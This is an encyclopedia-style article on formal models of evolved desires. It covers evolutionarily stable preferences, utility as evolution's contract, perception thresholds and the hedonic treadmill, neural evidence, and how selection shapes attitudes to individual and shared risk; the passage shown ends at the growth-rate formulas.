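# Formal Models of Evolved Desires

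## What a formal model of evolved desire contains

A formal model of evolved desire is a mathematical model of a selection process, used to derive what the survivors will want. Economists have built most of these models, and biologists and philosophers have also contributed. The models cover everyday desires: how much risk an organism will accept, how long it will wait for a benefit, and how much it cares what happens to others. They all address why organisms want food, status, safety and one another's company if selection rewards only reproduction, and whether those wants can be derived from the selection process instead of assumed.

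For a long time, economists took preferences as given. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, note that economists traditionally considered questions such as why people are as impatient as they are to be outside their field. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call the usual procedure "creationist" because the theorist assumes a few plausible axioms about choice and deduces behaviour from them, without explaining where the axioms came from. An evolutionary model explains preferences by showing which ones would have outgrown the alternatives in a specified environment.

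This approach has proved easier to apply to the desires for food and sex than to the desire for status. Biologically, food and sex are intermediate goods, valuable only because they help produce offspring. An individual has too few offspring to learn from them which of its choices were good, so an appetite for food serves it better than a bare wish for descendants. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) thought a biological origin for the concern with status eminently plausible and counted several serious attempts to derive one, but judged that none was yet definitive.

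### The parts of a model

A *type* is the inherited trait on which selection acts. In most of these models the type is a *utility function*, a numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent acts as if to maximise. The "as if" leaves open whether anything in the agent corresponds to the numbers, though some authors argue that brain activity does. For most purposes only the order matters. The survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) therefore counts two utility functions as one type whenever they rank everything the same way, as they do if one is double the other.

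*Fitness* is a type's long-run success in leaving copies of itself, and it is usually measured by the type's growth rate. Even a small difference in growth rate can eventually make one type dominant. Suppose two types start out equally common and one leaves 2 per cent more copies per generation. After 100 generations it makes up about 88 per cent of the population, and after 300 generations about 99.7 per cent. This is why theorists think they can ignore all but the fastest-growing type, provided the environment stays the same for long enough.

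*Material payoff* is what an interaction adds to an agent's fitness, regardless of what the agent wants. An animal that enjoys fighting for its own sake gains utility from a fight but loses material payoff if it is wounded. This distinction is central because the question is always which utility function gives its carriers the most material payoff, and that need not be the one that values only material payoff. Wanting only one's own material payoff is called *material self-interest*, and economists call an agent of this type *Homo oeconomicus*.

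Alger and Weibull say that economists seldom model fitness explicitly and instead use material payoff as a proxy for it. This does little harm in models of how two people treat each other. It would not work in models of patience or risk, where the timing of births and deaths is central, so theorists specify the ages at which carriers of each type reproduce and die, and how fast the type grows as a result.

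A loop connects these parts. As Alger describes it in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, individuals inherit preferences, the preferences determine their choices, and the choices determine their evolutionary success. That success then changes how common each preference is in the next generation. Selection acts on desires only through behaviour, so if two desires never lead to different acts, selection cannot favour one over the other, however different they feel.

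Some researchers use this to work backwards from behaviour to preferences. A project described on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, first finds which pattern of choices would survive evolution, then looks for preferences that would represent that pattern. Preferences derived this way summarise successful behaviour, and showing that the organism has them in any richer sense requires a further argument.

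### A game and a test

Most of the models about dealings between agents use games, and one game can carry the examples. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The material payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 4 for the other |
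| You defect | 4 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

Defecting brings you more whatever the other player does. You get 4 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if you both defect, you each get 1 instead of the 2 you would each have got by cooperating.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player could increase their own utility by changing only their own strategy. If both players want only their own material payoff, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. If they want something else, the equilibrium may be different, even though the numbers in the table stay the same.

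The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the test for survival in 1973 for agents that do not choose. Each individual is born with a fixed strategy and plays it against everyone. Suppose the whole population, the *residents*, plays a strategy x, and then a few *mutants* appear who play y. If every possible mutant earns less on average than the residents while it is rare, x is evolutionarily stable.

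To write this down, let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against y, and let ε be the mutants' share of the population. If the population is very large and individuals meet at random, everyone faces the same chance ε of meeting a mutant. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, the following holds whenever ε is small enough:

(1 − ε) · π(x, x) + ε · π(x, y) > (1 − ε) · π(y, x) + ε · π(y, y)

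The left side is a resident's average payoff and the right side is a mutant's. Suppose one individual in a hundred is a cooperating mutant and the rest are defectors. A defector earns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 and a cooperator earns 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the mutants fail. With the roles reversed, resident cooperators earn 1.98 and the rare defectors earn 3.97. Defection is stable under these conditions and cooperation is not, even though everyone in a population of cooperators earns twice as much as in a population of defectors.

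Since ε is small, nearly all the weight falls on encounters with residents. A stable x must therefore satisfy

π(x, x) ≥ π(y, x) for every y,

and where the two sides are equal, the rare meetings with mutants break the tie: x must then do better against y than y does against itself. The inequality on its own line is also the condition for x played against x to be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Alger and Weibull draw the consequence, which is a little disconcerting. A population that plays an evolutionarily stable strategy behaves exactly like a population of self-interested calculators, though its members may want nothing at all. An observer who sees only the behaviour learns nothing from it about desire.

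### When preferences evolve

To learn something about desire, the theorist lets individuals inherit utility functions and choose their own strategies. The residents now have a utility function f and the mutants another, g. Everyone does as well as they can by their own utility function, given how the others behave, until play reaches a Nash equilibrium. Only then does the theorist count material payoffs. The preference f is stable against g if

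residents' average material payoff > mutants' average material payoff

in every such equilibrium, for all sufficiently small shares of mutants. An *evolutionarily stable preference* passes this test against every rival preference that the model admits.

Unlike a fixed inherited strategy, an inherited preference can produce opposite acts in different populations. Consider a mutant who values the other player's material payoff half as much as its own. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 plus half of 4, or 2, and defecting is worth 1 plus half of 1, or 1.5, so the mutant cooperates. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 plus half of 2, or 3, and defecting is worth 4, so it defects. Suppose players can't observe each other's preferences and mutants are one in a hundred of the population. Among self-interested residents, a mutant expects to meet a defector, so it cooperates and earns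 an average of 0.02, while the residents earn 1.03. Among individuals born to cooperate with everyone, it defects and earns 3.97.

The order of events in this test depends on how fast behaviour and preferences change. Theorists usually assume that individuals adapt their behaviour within a lifetime or less, while the mix of preferences in the population shifts slowly, so play can settle before selection has changed that mix much. The test requires only that mutants be unable to invade a population when it is in equilibrium, and theorists do not claim that real populations always are.

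Alger and Weibull call a preference stable only if it does strictly better than its rare rivals in every equilibrium. They call it unstable if even one mutant does better in one equilibrium whenever that mutant is sufficiently rare. Many preferences are neither. In a population of self-interested defectors, for example, a mutant that simply likes defecting will also defect and earn exactly what everyone else earns, so selection in this game will neither remove it nor spread it. Theorists avoid this problem by testing a preference only against *behaviourally distinct* rivals, those that would never choose an act the resident might have chosen in the same position. Claims about which desire survives are therefore, strictly, claims about a family of desires that lead to the same behaviour in the situations modelled. Material self-interest and a taste for defection lead to the same choice in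 this game but to different choices in other games.

The test is also mostly static. It compares one resident with one mutant, while real populations contain many variants in shifting proportions. A preference may resist every invader even if no population would evolve it from its starting point.

### Where the models came from

Economics and biology were exchanging ideas before any of this work. Robson recalls that Charles Darwin took a key insight from Thomas Malthus, who had argued that population tends to outgrow production, and that Adam Smith's invisible hand seems to have inspired Darwin as well. The modern question arose in economics, in work on firms. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 asked whether competition could justify assuming that firms maximise profit, even if no manager tries to. Gary Becker in 1976 and Jack Hirshleifer in 1977 and 1978 applied the idea to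 people, Becker in a paper on altruism and Hirshleifer in a general case for giving economics a biological basis.

The work then split into two lines that remain largely separate, one of which deals with how agents treat one another. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a disposition to act against one's narrow interest can be beneficial if others can detect it. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari built the model that most later work builds on, in which players know each other's preferences and a taste for reciprocity is stable. They proposed treating preferences as the outcome of an evolutionary process instead of assuming them. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt named this the indirect evolutionary approach in 1998, because selection acts on behaviour indirectly, through preferences.

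The other line is demographic and deals with risk and time. *Biological Economics* collects papers from across the field, including several early landmarks of this line: Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart on the Malthusian selection of preferences (1990), Alan Rogers on patience (1994) and Arthur Robson on risk (1996). Robson has worked on these questions ever since, often with Larry Samuelson of Yale. The two published a long handbook chapter, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2011), and Cambridge University Press has announced their book of the same title for about 30 September 2026. Its chapters range from the origin of utility functions, through impatience and risk, to whether utility is a matter of pleasure.

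### Five choices that settle the prediction

The models share the definitions and the test, but two theorists can still derive opposite desires, because each has to specify some facts about the environment before the test gives an answer. Five of these facts matter most, and a reader can usually trace a claim that evolution produces selfish, patient or kind agents back to them.

A formal model specifies what agents inherit and from whom. Genes pass from parents to offspring, so a genetic type succeeds when its carriers have children who survive, while a cultural type succeeds when other people imitate its carriers. A celibate teacher with a thousand pupils fails by the genetic measure but succeeds by the cultural one, and the desires that make someone a good teacher may spread as a result. The theorist also decides which types are possible. A preference left out of the model cannot invade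 the population, so allowing only a few kinds of mutant makes the resident preference look more stable than it is.

A formal model also specifies which risks agents share. A fall from a tree kills one individual, while a drought strikes all carriers of a type in the same year. In Robson's 1996 model, a type whose members face their risks separately outgrows one whose members face them together, even when the odds for each individual are identical. Robson and Robalino infer that selection could have left people with a greater dislike of shared risks than of individual ones, a difference that an axiomatic theory would have had no particular reason to look for.

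The inequality above also makes a third, strong assumption, that individuals meet at random. Individuals who stay near their birthplace tend to meet their relatives, so a mutant may meet other mutants much more often than a resident does. This difference is called *assortment*, and its index runs from 0 among strangers to 1 among clones. At 0, the rare cooperator earns next to nothing, as shown above. At 1, it meets only other cooperators and earns 2, while the resident defectors earn 1. For intermediate cases, Alger and Weibull report that selection favours a blend of self-interest and *Kantian concern*, the weight an individual gives to what its act would yield if others did the same.

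Much also depends on whether agents can see each other's motives. The survey finds that selection favours material self-interest when motives are hidden, the population is large and agents meet at random. When motives are visible, it finds that self-interest is unstable in virtually all games, because others adjust their behaviour to the kind of agent they see. Visibility is a fragile assumption, though. *Recent Developments in Evolution* raises the problem of mimics, agents that display the prevailing preferences but privately pursue material payoff. If mimics can arise, a model needs to let the signals evolve along with the motives, and the results may no longer hold.

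Perception matters even when an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do. In that case, Alger and Weibull find that material self-interest is stable against every behaviourally distinct rival, but they assume that the agent sees its options and their payoffs without error. If the agent misperceives them, a preference for something other than material payoff can be stable, as Luis Rayo and Gary Becker argued in 2007. What the agent perceives accurately matters as much. Robson and Robalino describe a forager that must decide which food to look for and where. If the chances of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the right behaviour directly, and the forager would not need desires. If the chances change too fast for that and the forager can observe them, it does better with a utility function and the freedom to act on what it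 sees.

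## Deciding which outcomes an organism is made to want, and how strongly

A forager with a utility function decides for itself where to look for food. In 1994 the game theorist Kenneth Binmore compared this arrangement to a principal-agent problem in economics. The usual example is a firm whose owner, the principal, sees only the profits, while the manager, the agent, knows the daily business and how hard he is working. The owner therefore writes a contract under which the manager gains when the firm does. In Binmore's comparison, natural selection is the owner, the individual is the manager, and the utility function is the contract.

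Natural selection produces this contract without anyone designing it. Present appetites come from the ancestors who left the most descendants, so they reflect long-run consequences that no living individual has had time to observe. The individual, however, can observe current conditions, such as this year's drought or the herd in the next valley.

An example shows how much such local knowledge can help. Suppose fish gather in the river in half of all generations and in the lake in the other half. A forager catches one on 60 per cent of days in the right place and on 20 per cent in the wrong one. A forager born to fish only the river, or only the lake, therefore succeeds on 40 per cent of days on average. More generations of selection would not improve either habit, because neither place is better on average. A forager that likes fish and can see where they gather succeeds on 60 per cent of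 days. In Robson and Robalino's fuller version, the forager must also divide its time among several foods. The best desire then ranks every mixture of foods by the offspring it yields, so the forager acts on the benefits of a balanced diet without having to discover them.

Inheriting desires also takes less information than inheriting complete instructions. Robson considers an individual that must choose between N consumption bundles, offered two at a time. Instructions for every pair would have to cover N(N − 1)/2 cases, or 4,950 if there are 100 bundles. An individual that inherits a value for each bundle needs only 100 numbers and the ability to compare two of them. He draws a similar lesson from the chess computer Deep Blue. Such a program can search only a few moves ahead, so it scores the positions it reaches by which pieces are left and where they stand. The scores can come from statistics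 on many complete games. A rook, like food, is valuable for what it usually leads to. Programmers face much the same problem when they design reward functions (rules that score a learning program's experience) for learners of limited ability.

The comparison with a firm is imperfect. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) points out that selection, unlike an employer, can change what an agent wants. Selection and the organism also have no conflict of interest over information, but selection has no way to pass that information on. For example, people are not born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system will give them healthier children, but such a mate seems to smell good to them.

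Rayo and Robson admit that desires are not the only solution. An organism could act just as well if it wanted only offspring and knew everything its ancestors' history could teach, or if it had no wants at all and a built-in reaction to every situation. They consider the first unrealistic and think the second would require an impossibly long list of reactions, but they allow that the method our ancestors ended up with may have been a harmless accident of history. Their argument therefore shows that desires work well, but leaves open whether selection had to produce them.

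### Why the desire is not simply for offspring

Robson and Robalino use a simple calculation to show the disadvantage of wanting only offspring and having to learn from the few one has which choices produce them. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B reverses these probabilities and averages 4/3. An individual with no inherited preference between them tries each option once, then commits to whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random if they tied.

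A gives more in 4/9 of cases, B gives more in 1/9, and they tie in the remaining 4/9. The individual therefore settles on A two-thirds of the time and on B one-third of the time, and averages

(2/3)(5/3) + (1/3)(4/3) = 14/9, or about 1.56 offspring.

An individual born preferring A always chooses it and averages 5/3 (about 1.67). If the two types start out equally common, this 7 per cent advantage per generation makes the type born preferring A about four times as numerous as the other after twenty generations. More trials would narrow the gap, but slowly. After three trials of each option, an individual without the inborn preference would still pick B about 21 per cent of the time.

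The inherited preference is an advantage only while A remains the better option. If B becomes better, the individual that experiments will sometimes notice, while the individual born preferring A will keep choosing it. Something like this seems to have happened to people. Rayo and Robson point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while fertility fell, and observe that people now readily give up expected offspring to consume more of other things. The economist Robin Hanson forecasts that our descendants will eventually value reproduction directly.

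### Correcting what the agent misjudges

An individual that understood how the world worked might not need trial and error. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) prove that an agent that fully understood the causes and odds it faced would do best if it wanted only descendants. On their account, real agents have other desires because they misread their evidence.

In their model an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. It goes on to survive and reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It does not know p or q, but it receives a signal about each. The important restriction is that it has to use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate, even if some signals are much more reliable than others. Success gives the agent one unit of utility, and eating gives it y units whatever happens afterwards. If δ is its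 estimate of p − q, it accepts when y + δ is greater than zero. An agent with y = 0 eats purely as a means to survival. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best value of y satisfies

E(true p − q, given that δ = −y) = 0.

The agent should be undecided exactly when someone who read the same evidence correctly would be. If the agent's own estimates are right at that point, y should be zero. If they are wrong, a nonzero y, meaning a liking or dislike for the act itself, improves its choices.

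In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is random noise between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. An agent that cares only about success succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best y is 1/3, and an agent with that much liking for the act succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time. An agent that knew the true q would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so the desire recovers a little under half of the success lost to bad information.

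Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust tastes much more easily than it can improve beliefs. If some individuals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the most beneficial degree of liking, however complicated the reason it helps. Building in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. They also show that even the best single rule for interpreting signals leaves errors for desires to correct, because no one rule suits every situation.

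The strength of a desire is therefore a poor guide to the value of its object. Courtship matters greatly to reproduction, but an individual that likes sex and knows what leads to it needs no separate taste for courting. An agent's average error in valuing an option is a poor guide to how strongly it should want that option, because a small push changes the decision only when the agent is close to undecided. An agent that overrates an option on average may still underrate it in close cases, and so benefit from wanting it more. When the agent's information is nearly worthless, the best push becomes overwhelming. People can stop themselves blinking for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because our ancestors were unlikely ever to have good evidence that not blinking was wise.

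They use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A hunter deciding whether to set out has fairly good information about the dangers of the trip, because migration patterns and hunting methods change quickly and he can observe the changes. The same man with a steak in front of him may judge that food is plentiful and the steak unnecessary. That judgement is less trustworthy, since many years without famine do not mean there will be none next year. He would therefore benefit from a craving that is strong when the steak is in front of him and weaker when the animal has yet to be hunted. Selection could produce this by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at, which would push him to eat it without also pushing him to hunt in bad conditions. People who put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner are dealing with a desire of this kind. On this account, the conflict between craving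 and judgement would have been useful even in the environment where the craving evolved.

### How strong the desire should be

According to Robson and Rayo (2014), the best strength for a desire depends on both how useful its object is and how ignorant the agent is of the object's significance. Many people assume that only usefulness matters.

The formal version has an agent choosing an action x, which is best when it matches some unknown state of the world σ. Fitness is −(x − σ)², so larger mismatches cost more. Selection has in effect stored an estimate s of the state, based on conditions that stayed constant over evolutionary time. The agent has its own estimate t, from local conditions. Let λ be the precision of the inherited estimate as a share of the precision of both together. The best choice is the weighted average λs + (1 − λ)t, but the agent knows only t. Rayo and Robson show that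 it will nevertheless make this choice if its utility is

fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)] · (x − s)².

The second term is a desire to act near s for its own sake. If the two estimates are equally precise, λ is 0.5 and the desire has a weight of 1. If the inherited estimate is nine times as precise, λ is 0.9 and the weight is 9. If the inherited estimate is 10 and the agent's own evidence points to 20, the agent chooses 15 in the first case and 11 in the second. An agent with perfect information of its own gives the second term no weight and pursues only fitness.

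Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker crossing Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. They say rivers are the greater danger overall, because the hiker has to cross so many, yet he worries about the polar bears. There are few good reasons to approach a large carnivore, so an inherited fear can safely determine what he does. But he often has good reasons to cross a river, and his own judgment of the crossing is a better guide than any instinct. They also cite Michael Cook and Susan Mineka's work on monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learn one by watching a frightened monkey. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way.

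The evidence from monkeys fits the model, but it would fit almost any evolutionary account, since snakes presumably killed more monkeys than flowers did. The comparison of bears and rivers distinguishes the two views better, because the greater danger arouses less fear. But that comparison is only an anecdote, and the paper is a preliminary draft that does not test it.

### Whether the preferences are real

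These results all concern agents that behave as if they had certain desires. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) argues on philosophical grounds for the stronger claim that we should expect selection to produce states in the nervous system that represent the values of an animal's available actions. These states need not be conscious, and he attributes them to some insects as well as to rats and people.

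His argument starts from the different costs and benefits an animal has to weigh. A watering hole may have a predator beside it, and the animal may also be hungry, tired or looking for a mate. It has only one body, so drinking rules out most other activities. If its nervous system values all these options on a common scale, it can compare water with safety and choose sensibly. No physical quantity such as calories could serve as the scale, because what the animal needs most keeps changing.

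The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that most animals do not need to assign values to outcomes. He thought a fixed ranking of drives would be enough, since signals from inside the body are reliable when an animal's parts do not benefit from misleading one another. Some behaviour does work this way. Sea slugs would eat their own eggs if a hormone did not stop them from eating while they lay, and this process does not require them to place a low value on eggs as food. Spurrett replies that bodily signals are often ambiguous even when they are not deceptive, and that a fixed ranking misses opportunities. An animal that always put safety before food could never accept a tiny risk for a large meal, whereas very hungry animals often take risks that well-fed ones avoid.

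Spurrett concludes that selection will favour preferences if their benefits outweigh the burden of the nervous tissue they require, if the animal's muscles have more than one use, and if variation happens to supply a workable design. He expects real animals to have a patchwork of preferences. An animal might make fine distinctions among foods, for example, but have only a crude switch between feeding and fleeing. His account supports the idea that utility can be something real inside an animal, but gives less support to the single consistent ranking of everything that economists usually assume.

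Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, objects to treating fitness and utility as nearly the same. He accepts that organisms will often prefer what is good for their fitness, although people may also want what is merely popular or entertaining. But an economist's agent picks the best of all available actions, while selection accumulates small improvements and can get stuck at a point from which every small change makes things worse. Showing that a desire would be the best possible one therefore doesn't show that it evolved. Samuelson and Swinkels avoid this problem in their model by assuming that fitness rises towards a single best y, so that small changes in how much an organism likes steak can eventually reach it. This assumption might not hold in models with many interacting desires.

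### Limited perception

The utility functions so far have had perfect resolution, as if an animal could detect any difference in quality between two meals. Robson compares a real nervous system to a voltmeter. If the user sets the range too high, the needle barely moves, and if the range is too low, the needle jams against the stop. To get a useful reading, the user has to set the range to suit the likely voltages.

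To turn this into a model, suppose an individual has to choose between two outcomes, drawn independently from the same distribution. It can tell only whether each outcome lies above or below a threshold. If they fall on opposite sides it picks the better one. If they fall on the same side it has to guess, and is wrong half the time. Let ξ be the share of outcomes below the threshold. The chance of an error is

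½ξ² + ½(1 − ξ)²,

which is smallest when ξ is ½. The threshold belongs at the median, where the individual chooses wrongly 25 per cent of the time. If the threshold were so high that only a tenth of outcomes exceeded it, the error rate would be 41 per cent.

With N thresholds there are N + 1 intervals, and errors occur only when both outcomes land in the same one. The error rate is smallest when all the intervals are equally likely, and it is then

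(N + 1) · ½ · [1/(N + 1)]² = 1/(2(N + 1)).

Nine thresholds, placed at the deciles so that they divide the outcomes into ten equally common groups, reduce the chance of choosing the worse of two outcomes to 5 per cent. The individual's utility from an outcome is the number of thresholds it exceeds. As thresholds are added, utility approaches the outcome's percentile rank, so it rises steeply where outcomes are common and slowly where they are rare. Strength of feeling therefore depends little on absolute value. A given improvement raises utility a lot if it falls in the range where the individual usually has to choose.

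The calculation counts every error equally, although confusing two nearly identical meals does less harm than confusing a feast with a famine. Robson acknowledges that expected fitness might be a more appropriate criterion, and that using it would move a single threshold from the median to the mean. The difference can be small. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and low ones are common, with a share √x of them below any level x. A threshold at the median, 0.25, gives an error rate of 25 per cent and an average chosen outcome of 0.458. A threshold at the mean, 0.33, gives slightly more errors, 25.6 per cent, but a higher average outcome of 0.462.

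When there are many thresholds, their best spacing depends on whether the aim is to minimise errors or lost fitness. Two outcomes in the same narrow interval differ by a third of its width on average, so errors in wider intervals lose more fitness. Minimising lost fitness therefore moves some thresholds out of the regions where outcomes are most common, to narrow the intervals elsewhere. If outcomes are eight times as common in one region as in another, minimising errors makes the thresholds there eight times as dense, while minimising lost fitness makes them only four times as dense. Utility is still steepest where outcomes are most common under either criterion.

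Thresholds are a simplification, since they imply that utility jumps at certain points and stays flat between them. Nick Netzer, Robson and two colleagues published a smoother model in 2024, in which the individual perceives each outcome through a curved scale with some random noise. Robson and Robalino keep the thresholds because it is much easier to work out how thresholds would move when circumstances change.

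### Why satisfaction fades

If the best thresholds depend on which outcomes are common, they need to move when different outcomes become common. Robson and Robalino describe a simple rule for moving them. Whenever an outcome lands in an interval, the thresholds at its two ends move a small step towards each other. A threshold moves up when an outcome lands in the interval just above it and down when one lands in the interval just below, so it stops drifting only when the two intervals are equally likely. The individual ends up with thresholds very close to the best ones without knowing anything about the distribution in advance.

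They simulate what happens when life improves. An individual with nine thresholds receives 20,000 outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distribution then shifts permanently, raising the average outcome from 0.5 to 0.83, and the simulation runs for another 80,000 periods. Before the shift, an outcome exceeds 4.5 of the nine thresholds on average. Immediately afterwards, before the thresholds adjust, it exceeds about 7.8. The thresholds then move up until an outcome is again equally likely to fall in any of the ten intervals they create, and average utility returns to its original level even though the average outcome is still 0.83.

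Psychologists call this return to baseline the hedonic treadmill. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) reported that students in Ann Arbor, Michigan, were about as satisfied with life as students in Los Angeles, although the Ann Arbor students predicted that people in Los Angeles would be considerably more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman regarded this prediction as an illusion that might lead people to move for bad reasons. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that the gap between expected and actual satisfaction may be useful. A person who foresaw that every pleasure would fade might put too little effort into obtaining it, so selection could favour people whose choices are guided by expectations that differ from the satisfaction they later feel.

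Unlike a single jump, steady improvement in outcomes raises average utility for as long as it continues. The thresholds keep rising but lag behind the outcomes, so an unusually large share of outcomes falls in the upper intervals. If the trend makes each of the ten intervals one percentage point more likely than the one below it, average utility is about 5.3 instead of 4.5. An equally strong decline lowers it to about 3.7.

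Robson and Robalino propose this as the origin of a taste for rising income. Wages tend to rise with time in a job, and economists usually explain this by saying that firms train their workers and then pay them to stay. In 1993 Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens pointed out that wages also rise for airline pilots and intercity bus drivers, although pilots get most of their training in the military and bus drivers have little room to improve. A liking for rising pay would explain these cases. However, the derivation requires people to foresee how their own thresholds will move, while Robson and Samuelson's account of the treadmill requires that they don't. A theorist who wants both results has to explain why people foresee the change in one decision but not in the other.

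The same model offers an explanation of the Easterlin paradox, which the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. Richer people report more satisfaction with life than poorer people at any given time, but there is less evidence that satisfaction rises over the years as everyone gets richer. In the model, an outcome gives high utility when it is high by current standards, and general growth raises those standards along with the outcomes. This explanation works only if people's thresholds reflect the range of incomes around them. If each person's thresholds adapted fully to their own income, the rich would be no more satisfied than the poor. The paradox is also disputed, and Easterlin was still answering critics in 2022.

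### Evidence from brains

Schulz raises a problem for any claim that happiness "returns" to an earlier level. In the standard economic theory of choice under risk, an agent's utilities represent its ranking of gambles, and any rescaling that keeps the relative gaps between utilities is equally correct. It is therefore meaningless to say that a utility of 4.5 before a change of preferences equals a utility of 4.5 after it. Schulz allows that the comparison can be meaningful if utility stands for a physical quantity, such as the strength of an expectation of reward. The treadmill model therefore needs evidence that utility is something measurable in the nervous system.

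Robson and Robalino rely mainly on an experiment that William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz published in 2014. The experimenters gave two monkeys repeated choices between a certain amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. They found the certain amount that each monkey treated as equal to each gamble, and used these amounts to work out the monkey's utility for different quantities of juice. The utility curve rose slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, and it correctly predicted choices involving gambles that had not been used to construct it. The experimenters then gave the monkeys unexpected amounts of juice and recorded neurons that release dopamine. The neurons' firing rates followed much the same curve as the utilities.

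This is good evidence that the curve corresponds to something in the brain, at least in two monkeys drinking juice. It is weaker evidence that the firing causes choices, because the firing was recorded after rewards that the monkeys had not chosen. Spurrett describes experiments that come closer to showing this, in which monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one of them. Neurons that control eye movements were more active for the more rewarding target before the eyes moved.

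Other studies support the idea that the scale adapts. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz recorded neurons at the front of monkeys' brains while offering rewards two at a time. If a monkey preferred reward A to B and B to C, many of these neurons responded strongly to B when the alternative was C and weakly when it was A. In 1949 David Zeaman found that rats switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than rats that had always received the large one. Rats switched from the large reward to the small one ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small one.

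None of this shows that the animals felt more or less pleasure. Robson and Robalino distinguish utility that merely describes choices, utility that exists as neural activity and drives choices, and utility that the individual feels. They argue firmly for the second and only tentatively for the third. Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does. Schultz emphasises its part in learning, while the neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks it reflects wanting something, which need not be the same as enjoying it. Pleasure seems to be more closely connected with the brain's opioid receptors. A 2017 experiment by Jetro Tuulari and colleagues found that eating releases the brain's own opioids whether or not the meal is palatable, so the release cannot be a simple measure of enjoyment. This leaves a gap in the explanation of the hedonic treadmill and the Easterlin paradox, because the model describes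 a neural quantity, while the surveys record what people say about their lives.

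## Deriving attitudes to risk

Most choices have uncertain outcomes, so an organism that wants food also needs an attitude to gambles over food. Theorists derive that attitude by asking which gambles make a type's population grow fastest. The answer depends on whether members of the type win or lose independently or all together.

### When each individual takes its own chance

Suppose each member of a large population has an equal chance of leaving 0.5 or 2 offspring, independently of the others. (An outcome of 0.5 means that half the individuals with that outcome leave one offspring and the other half leave none.) About half the population gets the better outcome in each generation, so the population multiplies by the average, 1.25. After 100 generations it is about 4.9 billion times its original size. A type whose members all had the same prospects, with an average of 1.25 offspring each,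 would grow just as fast. Selection therefore favours the option with the highest expected number of offspring, regardless of the spread around it.

People and animals are often cautious about food, and selection can favor this caution even though it is indifferent to gambles over offspring. Let f(r) be the expected number of offspring from r units of food. Robson and Robalino show that selection ranks individual gambles over food by the average of f, so f acts as a utility function. If each extra unit of food adds fewer expected offspring than the one before, the agent will dislike gambling with food.

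For example, let f(r) be the square root of r, so that 1 unit of food yields one offspring, 4 units yield two and 9 units yield three. A gamble with equal chances of 1 and 9 units averages 5 units of food but only two offspring. A certain 4 units would also yield two offspring, so the agent should prefer a certain 4.5 units to the gamble.

The curve can also bend the other way. In *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, Collins, Baer and Weber describe a 1979 model by Rubin and Paul in which a man needs a certain income to attract a mate. Just below that income he has little to lose and should gamble, but just above it he should play safe, because a small loss could leave him without a mate. An observer who recorded only his income would think his taste for risk had changed, but he is risk-neutral about mates throughout.

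A utility curve with both kinds of bend might explain why people refuse gambles with moderate stakes but buy lottery tickets. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed a curve that flattens at first and then steepens at high levels of wealth. But if utility depended on wealth alone, economic growth would move people towards the steep part, and smaller prizes would be enough to tempt them. Prizes have instead grown as people have become richer. In 1992 Robson pointed out that this makes sense if people also care about status, meaning their place in the distribution of wealth. When everyone's wealth doubles, it takes twice as large a prize to lift someone from the middle of the distribution to the top. He assumed this concern with status instead of deriving it.

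The best gamble depends on the curve, so it can change with the environment. A type that can tell which environment it is in and choose its gambles to suit has the same advantage as the forager that can see where the fish are. Evolution therefore need not produce a fixed degree of caution, and an evolutionary account is compatible with people taking more risks in some circumstances than in others.

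### When everyone shares the same chance

Now suppose all carriers of the type share one draw per generation, perhaps because their food depends on the same rains. Each individual's odds are unchanged, but the whole type now doubles in a good generation and halves in a bad one. A hundred generations will typically contain about fifty of each, which brings the type back to about its original size.

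To compare the two cases, let the outcomes be f₁ and f₂ offspring, each with probability ½. A type's growth rate is the logarithm of its growth, divided by the number of generations. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, and over many generations the sum settles down to an average. The growth rates are

individual risk: ln[(f₁ + f₂)/2]

shared risk: ½ ln f₁ + ½ ln f₂.

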